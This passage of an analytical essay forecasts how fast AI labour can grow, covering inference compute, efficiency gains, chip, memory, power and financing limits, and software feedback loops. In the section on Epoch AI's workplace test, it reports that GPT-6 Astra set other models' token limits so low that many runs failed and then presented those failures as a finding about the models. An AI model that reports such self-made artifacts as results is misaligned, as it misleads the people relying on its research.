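These figures show what testers run, and testers want results for the newest models at almost any price. Businesses are more selective, and in Ramp's data frontier models made up only 45 per cent of American businesses' usage by September 2026. Anthropic recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most tasks, and even smaller models for simple work such as sorting documents. The workforce that companies run therefore probably grows at a rate between those in the first and third rows.

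### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that recent models improve in a way that makes them more expensive to use. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

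In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from this extra reasoning. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and fitted a straight line. He used the line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored if it had written as few tokens as the older model. He attributed the gap between that score and the older model's to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

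| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens. If each token takes the same compute, a given stock of chips can run only a thirtieth as many workers reasoning at this length. At 7.5x growth a year, it would take 20 months to get back to the original number of workers.

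The evidence comes from one pair of models. Ord's extreme estimate of 92 per cent also results partly from fitting a straight line, which can't hold near a perfect score. When he fitted curves instead, longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, using the same data, had credited longer reasoning with about half of the improvement. Ord's estimate is higher partly because he allows for Sonnet 3.7 writing about twice as much as the older model even with its reasoning mode off.

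In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord adds that developers can't easily avoid these costs by training more. In OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Developers could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of training, but soon they won't be able to.

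Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this estimate depends on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's training, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little.

Epoch AI accepts that users pay for long reasoning every time, but doubts that the cost will stay high. Its main example is FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score eight months later at about a third of the cost. Anthropic had already made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7, the model Ord studied, and Sonnet 4. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, if costs fall 10x a year, a job that an AI system can first do for $50,000 costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. At 5x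 a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years.

More recent results support this reply. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its token prices by only 20 per cent, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens.

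Ord's and Epoch AI's claims can both be true, because Ord is mainly concerned with what a capability costs when it first appears and Epoch AI with how that cost changes afterwards. A workforce forecast depends partly on whether each new capability starts out more expensive than the last. Suppose a new capability costs ten times as much as a person doing the same work, and its cost falls 10x a year. It matches the human cost after 12 months. If the next capability arrives a year after the first and also starts at ten times the human cost, it matches that cost 12 months after the first did. If it starts at 30 times, it needs about 18 months to match the human cost, so the gap between the two grows from 12 months to about 18. Rising launch costs would therefore slow the spread of new abilities even if the cost of each one kept falling just as fast.

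### Larger tasks or more compute for the same task

A model may also cost more per task because its tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that analysts should compare a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same work. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than fixing one bug, but it also takes a programmer longer.

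In this invented example, a person costs $100 an hour.

| Model | Task, in human hours | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model A | 8 | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| New model B | 8 | $800 | $400 | 50% |

Both new models cost far more per task than the old one. Model A still does an hour of human work for $5, so a given budget buys as many worker-equivalents as before, and they can handle longer tasks. Model B costs $50 for an hour of human work, so the same budget buys only a tenth as many. A developer could repeat model A's kind of progress many times, but could repeat model B's only until the model cost as much as a person, which is one more doubling away.

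Redwood Research expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task up to some point, beyond which extra compute helps much less. For work that is easy to check, eight times as much compute beyond that point might allow tasks only twice as long. A more capable model moves the point towards longer tasks. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this shift, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more compute relative to the cost of human work. But its charts use invented data, so this account is a hypothesis.

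Analysts can test whether a fixed capability level is the right unit by comparing how fast cost per task and task length grow. If a model's longest reliable task grows 4x in a year and its cost per task grows 6x, an hour of human work has become 1.5 times as expensive to replace. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises another of Ord's essays, which suggests that agents' costs may be rising faster than the length of their tasks. Epoch AI objects that the essay considers only models that were the best available when they came out, so it misses how cheap each ability later became.

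Redwood Research's distinction doesn't explain the rising benchmark costs. The science and software-repair tests contain the same questions every year, so a person would take the same time to answer them. A newer model that costs more to run on these tests is therefore more expensive relative to a person than the older model was, although it may also answer harder questions that the older model got wrong.

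### Fewer, better workers

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the opposite objection, that a count of equal workers understates the growth in AI labour if developers can get more done with fewer, better ones. Users' choices give this some support. Someone who could run three copies of last year's model for the price of one copy of the newest, but chooses the newest, presumably expects it to achieve more than the three would. This is weaker evidence when users pay a flat subscription or pick the most powerful model out of habit.

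The formula that Cunningham and colleagues use for effective labour, C^γ × K, shows the trade-off between a model's capability, C, and the number of copies, K. Suppose a new model has twice the capability but needs three times the compute per copy, so the number of copies falls to a third. Effective labour then changes by a factor of 2^γ ÷ 3. It rises by a third if γ is 2, falls by a third if γ is 1, and stays the same if γ is about 1.6.

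But no single γ fits all work. In a task whose steps must all be right, a weak worker might get each step right 70 per cent of the time and a strong one 98 per cent. The table shows how many weak workers, each attempting the whole task independently, it takes to match one strong worker's chance of success, assuming someone can recognise a correct result.

| Steps in the task | One weak worker succeeds | One strong worker succeeds | Weak workers needed |
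|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 90% | 13 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 67% | about 1,400 |
| 40 | 0.00006% | 45% | about 930,000 |

A thousand weak workers are more than enough for the five-step task, fall somewhat short on the 20-step task and are nearly useless on the 40-step one. Adding weak workers helps even less if nobody can recognise a correct result. But if someone can check each step before the next begins, four attempts at a step give a 99 per cent chance that at least one is right. Four weak workers could then do better than the strong one, even on the longest task. Many weak workers are therefore most useful for work that people can divide into small pieces and check easily.

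Tasks that AI can't do at all also limit the value of extra copies. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours of that work. The person does the other 20 hours, then AI workers share the rest equally. With eight AI workers, the project takes 20 + 80 ÷ 8 = 30 hours. With 60, it takes about 21 hours, so 7.5 times as many AI workers finish the project only 1.4 times as fast. No number of AI workers could finish it in less than 20 hours. With a better model that could do 90 of the 100 hours, eight AI workers would be enough to finish in about 21 hours.

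This kind of limit is common in real jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He calls its ability "jagged" because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Most jobs also combine computer use with other tasks, such as dealing with people and the physical world.

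### Epoch AI's workplace test

Epoch AI has tested how far models can replace its own staff. In the October round, it judged models by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The round covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

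Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65 per cent is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Overall, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement.

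Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the six models in the November round, including those two, also fell short of the employee standard.

These tests cover one small research organisation, and their standard is strict, since a flawed draft that fails it can still save an employee time. But a larger test gave a similar result. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects with thousands of emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, did best but met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

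A doubling time describes growth only in work that AI can already do to the required standard. For other work, the number of AI workers is zero until a model first reaches that standard, and it can then be large at once because the developer can run many copies. A model has already reached the standard on one of Epoch AI's tasks, basic chart-making. Epoch AI dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

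### Choosing a level and resetting it

The right capability level is the lowest at which the people paying for the work would accept it, given a stated amount of checking and correction. The cheapest model that reaches this level determines how much compute a worker needs. If no model reaches it, forecasters should estimate when one will before applying a growth rate. They should measure cost per hour of human work replaced, so that a move to larger tasks doesn't look like a rise in cost.

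The test must also stay the same. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week in 2026, and Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 57 and then to 53. An analyst who kept the threshold at 60 would have concluded that Fable 5.1 could no longer do the work. In the last version, GPT-6 Astra also scored 53 but cost $3.26 per task, against $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Basing the count on Fable 5.1's cost would have made the workforce at that level look less than half its true size.

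Sometimes only the test needs replacing, not the capability level. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. The level needs resetting when the same compute produces more acceptable work if it runs fewer, better workers instead of more workers at the old level. In the 100-hour project, eight better workers finish about as soon as 60 old ones, so the company should switch if a better worker needs less than 7.5 times the compute of an old one. A forecast of its workforce should then use the higher level.

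After resetting the capability level, the analyst should start a new series and count workers at both the old and new levels for at least one date. Suppose a company can run a million workers at the old level or 100,000 at the new one. A year later, after 7.5x growth at both levels, it can run 7.5 million or 750,000. Comparing the first year's million with the second year's 750,000 would make the workforce appear to shrink by a quarter.

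## What could slow or speed up the growth of inference compute

The central estimate of 7.5x growth a year assumes that inference compute keeps growing 2.5x a year. If that rate fell to 1.5x while the compute efficiency gain stayed at 3x, AI labour would grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year. The doubling time would lengthen from 4.1 months to 12 × 0.693 ÷ ln(4.5) = 5.5 months. After three years, the workforce would be about 90 times its starting size instead of about 420 times. If compute stopped growing, the efficiency gain would still double the workforce every 7.6 months.

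Companies need processors, memory, chip packaging, data centers with electricity, and money to add compute. Whichever is scarcest limits growth, and that changes from year to year. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, names packaging as a limit in 2023, electric power in 2024 and 2025, and production of the chips themselves in 2026.

### Memory and packaging

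An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package. Most of the packaging uses CoWoS, a method belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor dies. AI companies could get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but they already used nearly all the memory and packaging capacity, so chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers expanded that capacity.

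Memory makers can switch DRAM production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's forecast that high-bandwidth memory will rise from 20 per cent of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30 per cent in 2027. Some expect almost 40 per cent by 2029. If total DRAM production stayed constant, high-bandwidth memory output would grow up to 1.5x in 2027 but only about 1.15x a year in the following two years. Further growth would have to come from new factories, and manufacturers cut investment in these in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money.

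SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. It has signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). SK Hynix has reason to exaggerate the shortage, since worried customers sign long contracts, but its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 80 per cent of its revenue, which would be hard to explain without a real shortage. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, so higher memory prices also reduce the number of chips a given budget buys.

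TSMC has expanded packaging faster than memory makers can build factories. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.1x, from an average of about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 54,000 in 2025. The total computing power of the chips sold grew 2.7x in 2025, so each packaging wafer carried about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before.

Forecasts of packaging capacity for 2027 differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, or 2.1x growth. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of 130,000 and 200,000, or 1.5x. If computing power per wafer again rises 1.3x, packaging would let chip sales grow between 2.0x and 2.8x in 2027. Packaging could therefore slow growth somewhat, but probably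 not to 1.5x.

Packaging capacity was still scarce in the second half of 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Testing also takes longer with each generation. Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long as Hopper chips, and Rubin chips could need up to seven times as long. Other suppliers may provide some relief. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast that Amazon will package some of its Trainium 3 chips with Intel's technology from the first half of 2027, and that Google will do the same with a later TPU in 2028.

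### Chip fabrication

AI companies used 12 per cent of advanced dies in 2025, which suggests that they have plenty of room to take processor capacity from other industries, but that room could disappear quickly. If their use of dies doubled every year and total output stayed constant, their share would reach 96 per cent in 2028.

The newest production lines filled up sooner. Epoch AI's 12 per cent covers several generations of manufacturing technology, but Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7 both need the 3-nanometre generation, which phone makers also use. CNAS reports that TSMC has run its 3-nanometre lines at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have booked the next generation, 2-nanometre, through 2028. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that both generations were still in short supply in September 2026.

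A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so TSMC's output today depends largely on investments it made several years ago. TSMC spent less on expansion in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom that followed ChatGPT, because its managers feared that demand might not last. But by July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. Much of the output from that equipment will arrive in 2028 or later, so fabrication is likely to limit growth most in 2026 and 2027.

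### Electric power and construction

Leading chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. For compute to grow 2.5x a year, the power supply for AI data centres therefore has to grow about 1.8x a year. Epoch AI estimates that these data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025. If the figure was 30 gigawatts, for example, it would have to reach about 170 gigawatts by the end of 2028. McKinsey projects that demand for data centres will reach 156 gigawatts in 2030, as quoted by The Information. Power could therefore become the main limit again within two or three years if chip production catches up with demand.

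The largest individual sites have so far grown fast enough not to slow the growth of inference compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year), and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3x a year). Developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

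A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so one that opens at the end of 2028 has to start construction around the end of 2026. If developers start fewer projects now, compute growth will slow mainly from 2028. Construction delays can also reduce chip production. CNAS points out that a company expecting a power shortage orders fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand.

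### Finance

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, while Nvidia puts the figure at up to $50 billion. Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for such projects with the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown 23 per cent a year. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

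Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was about to. On current trends, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). A company that passes this point isn't necessarily losing money, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But to keep increasing its spending, it has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

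Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how lenders treat Anthropic, a company with much less money of its own. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, outside investors had lent or committed to lend nearly $50 billion.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the protected debt carries 5.75 per cent interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 per cent. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has made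 a similar promise about the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. The unprotected loans support this, since the investors who made them accepted the risk that Anthropic might fail. But most of the money depended on the credit of Broadcom and Google, and investors committed it before AI shares fell in the autumn. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028, which would take roughly $700 billion at the price of the first deal. Smaller companies may run short of capital sooner. The Information's write-up of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, describes capital as the main bottleneck.

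Later in the decade, finance is the constraint most likely to bring compute growth down towards 1.5x a year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending by the largest cloud companies to rise steeply until 2027 and then level off. The table converts these forecasts into a workforce forecast, on the assumptions that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the stock of chips grows 2.5x in 2026, and the efficiency gain stays at 3x a year.

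| Year | Forecast spending | Growth in computing power bought | Growth in total stock | Growth in AI labour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1x | 2.3x | 6.8x | 4.3 months |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6x | 1.9x | 5.8x | 4.8 months |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4x | 1.7x | 5.0x | 5.2 months |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6x | 1.6x | 4.9x | 5.2 months |

Analysts expect spending to almost stop growing after 2027, but the stock of compute would still grow 1.9x in 2028 because its growth lags behind growth in purchases. They may also be too cautious about later years, as they were about 2026. Their forecast of 2026 spending rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But for compute to keep growing 2.5x a year, spending would have to grow about 1.7x a year and reach $5.4 trillion in 2030, roughly 5 per cent of the world's current economic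 output. Epoch AI argues that spending could grow this much only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

### What share prices can show

Shares in AI companies and their suppliers fell from October to December 2026. By the end of October, SK Hynix had fallen by just over half from its mid-year peak. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Xinhua reported a further sell-off on 4 December. Reuters attributed the drop on 5 November, the worst day for technology shares in a year, to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres.

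Share prices are a poor guide to how many chips companies will install, because they depend on the profits investors expect over many years and on how much investors will pay for risky profits. SK Hynix's shares would fall if customers were about to cancel orders. They would also fall if new factories were about to end the shortage and make memory cheap, which would speed up compute growth. SK Hynix reported record revenue while its shares were at half their peak. In late October, TSMC's shares were still up about 40 per cent for the year.

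Falling share prices can still slow construction, because a company must then sell more shares to raise the same amount of money. SK Hynix postponed the sale of shares in its American unit Solidigm in October and blamed the market. If the fall lasts, the levelling-off that analysts forecast becomes more likely. Cancelled orders, lower spending plans or higher interest rates on new AI debt would be stronger evidence of a slowdown.

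### Is demand outgrowing capacity?

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that a compute shortage was near or had already begun, because the number of tokens processed was growing about 10x a year while capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x. If demand for large models outgrows the supply of chips that can run them, providers can charge more. Customers with valuable work, such as programming, pay the higher price, and everyone else moves to smaller models.

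Epoch AI also estimated how much inference compute programmers alone might use. About 14 million software engineers used AI daily in 2025. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's staff, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers to, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce only about 500 million a second for a model like Kimi K2.6 with very long inputs. But the upper figure is based on a spending limit of $300 a day, and many engineers probably use much less than they're allowed.

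Some of the predicted effects are already visible. The price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Anthropic tightened its usage limits during busy hours. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how ChatGPT chooses by default which model answers each question, and how Anthropic made the smaller Claude Sonnet its default.

The 10x figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures use, which providers must have had the capacity to serve. Falling token prices also encouraged people to use more during the period, so demand for large models at a constant price may have grown much more slowly.

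Efficiency gains also relieve the shortage. A 3x gain each year would close the gap between hardware growth of 3.4x and demand growth of 10x. At the more recent hardware growth rate of 2.5x, demand would still outgrow capacity by a third each year, even with that gain. Most of the apparent gap therefore disappears for people who are satisfied with a fixed capability level, though those who always want the newest and largest model get less relief. Better efficiency also makes new uses worthwhile, and CNAS finds that growing demand has so far more than absorbed the savings.

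A shortage wouldn't by itself reduce the number of workers that a stock of chips can support, but it would let sellers charge higher markups, so an estimate of that number based on prices would be too low.

### What could speed growth up

Revenue is the most important factor that could speed up growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. That is more than the nearly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute by the third quarter. When a company can sell all the output its chips produce, buying more chips raises its revenue, which helps it borrow to buy more. But Axios notes that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. A company that overestimates demand is left paying for idle chips.

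New chips help too, and Nvidia had barely begun selling its Rubin generation by the autumn of 2026. Past chips got faster partly by using shorter numbers in their calculations, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI chips have already gone from 32 bits to as few as 4, a gain of about 8x, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Chips designed only for running models could provide some of the next gains. AI 2027 predicts that a leading developer will use them for most of its automated researchers in 2027. If these chips need the same scarce memory and TSMC wafers, they will add capacity by doing more work per wafer, not by increasing the total number of chips.

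A developer can increase inference compute much faster by moving chips from training and experiments to inference. Most of these chips can do either job, so the change could take weeks or months instead of years. The table shows the effect in the year of the change for a developer that starts with half of its compute on inference, with a 3x efficiency gain.

| Growth in total compute | Inference share | Growth in inference compute | Growth in AI labour | Doubling time |
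|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | stays at 50% | 2.5x | 7.5x | 4.1 months |
| 2.5x | rises to 75% | 3.75x | 11.3x | 3.4 months |
| 2.5x | falls to 40% | 2.0x | 6.0x | 4.6 months |
| 1.5x | rises to 75% | 2.25x | 6.8x | 4.4 months |

The last row shows that moving chips to inference could, for a year, offset most of a sharp slowdown in chip supply. The developer couldn't repeat the move on the same scale, and would have less compute for finding further efficiency gains.

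Competition between developers pushes down the share of compute used for inference. A company that stops training new models may lose its customers to one that continues, so it may prefer to limit customers' usage rather than stop training. AI 2027 forecasts that developers will devote a growing share of their compute to automating research and generating training data, both of which involve running models. Automated researchers are AI workers even though no customer pays for them, but a model that only writes text for training its successor uses inference compute without adding to the workforce available for other jobs. Counting all the chips that run models would therefore overestimate how much work AI can do for anyone other than the developers.

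## What could slow or speed up the efficiency gains

Efficiency gains account for slightly more than half of the growth in AI labour, since ln 3 is 1.10 and ln 2.5 is 0.92. The estimate of 3x a year is for 2024 and 2025, and developers can't keep repeating some of the methods that produced those gains. But AI systems that help improve AI software could push the rate well above 3x.

### Gains that run out

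Lower numerical precision is the clearest case of an efficiency gain that will run out. Developers can already store each of a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. Going from 4 bits to 1, the smallest possible size, would reduce memory use by only another factor of four, and the rounding would probably make the model's answers worse well before that. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can keep producing gains only while someone trains better large models.

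Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "fishing out" and says that in virtually every field economists have studied, keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research effort. AI companies have so far compensated by hiring quickly and giving researchers more computing power.

Growth in computing power may have produced many of the ideas behind the efficiency gains. Davidson argues that each increase in hardware scale let researchers make easy discoveries of methods that work only at that scale, and that these discoveries would stop if scale stopped growing. He compares two estimates of how fast training became more efficient on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. OpenAI held accuracy fixed, which leaves out gains that appear only in larger models, and found that efficiency doubled every 16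 months, or 1.7x a year. Epoch AI used a different method and found a doubling every nine months, or 2.5x a year. If scale explains the whole difference, growing hardware accounted for 44 per cent of the faster rate in log terms. A shortage of chips or money would then slow efficiency gains as well as compute growth, and a forecast that lowers only one of the two rates will probably be too optimistic.

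Old capabilities already get cheaper more slowly than new ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of a two-year-old capability falls about 4.7x a year, far less than when it was new. Dividing out the 1.49x yearly gain from cheaper chips leaves 3.2x for software. In the lowest score band used by Gundlach and colleagues, the price fell only 1.7x a year, which leaves about 1.1x for software. The efficiency gain for a workforce kept at one capability level for five years will therefore probably shrink, even if researchers keep making newer models cheaper at the same rate.

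### How much room is left

Software may still have a lot of room to improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, based on the computation a human brain does by adulthood. They think the best possible software would be far more efficient than the brain. Forethought, the research organisation that published their paper, also published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which estimates that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement (a factor of a million to ten quadrillion) will remain when AI systems can do all of AI research. At the recent growth rate of effective training compute, about 10x a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

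The comparison with people depends heavily on how one measures. At Epoch AI's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years. If training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as forecasters have assumed, it used only about 50 times as much computation as the brain. To get a ratio of 100,000, one has to assume a much less powerful brain or adjust heavily for what people learn that GPT-4 didn't.

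Learning efficiency also concerns training, while a head count depends on the compute needed to run a model, and AI may already run on less compute than the brain. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday for each AI worker, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Over eight hours, that is roughly 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, some 20 to 100 times less than the brain's figure. The brain is therefore evidence that training could take much less compute, but not that running a model could.

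If running costs fall only with the square root of training efficiency, Forethought's range implies that they could fall by a factor of a thousand to a hundred million. At 3x a year, even a thousandfold fall would take more than six years, so a hard limit is unlikely to matter in a five-year forecast unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

### The software feedback loop

Whether a software feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

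Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency has just doubled. Twice as many AI researchers are now at work. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, because they have already used the easier ideas. So:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
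|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | about 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 9.8 months | 8.1 months | 6.6 months | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |

Progress keeps its pace only if each doubling of research effort yields at least one doubling of efficiency (r of at least 1). If r is below 1, automating research produces a burst of progress that fades. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which improves its successor by only 1.5x. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last until the software approaches its limits.

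Measurements from several areas of software generally put r above 1, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude from them that there is a roughly even chance of a loop that speeds up progress. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that these measurements are poor. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, the likely values of r range from below 1 to above 1. Analysts usually measure research effort by counting papers or a laboratory's own staff and chips, which misses ideas from other fields or universities.

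Past data also come from a period when hardware was growing rapidly, whereas a software-only loop has to work with the chips it starts with. Davidson's median estimate for r was about 3 before adjusting for this. If r falls in proportion to the two ImageNet rates, the adjusted estimate is 3 × 9 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.7, which is still above 1, but not by much given how uncertain the data are.

### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

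The main objection to the loop is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A million extra researchers might achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips.

Economists describe such cases with a formula in which one input can partly replace another. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. With equal weights:

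pace of software progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily researchers can replace experiments. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the pace, however much there is of the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that with ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The formula gives about the same result. With K kept at 1, as in the table, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, which leaves (½)^(−5) = 32.

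| Growth in research labour | Speed-up, ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5x | 2.5x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 1,000x | 10x | 3.8x | 2.0x |
| unlimited | 32x | 4x | 2x |

With ρ = −0.2, 1,000 times as many researchers would achieve ten years of efficiency gains in one year, so the limit hardly rules out an explosion. With ρ = −1, no number of researchers could more than double the pace, which would raise a yearly gain from 3x to 9x.

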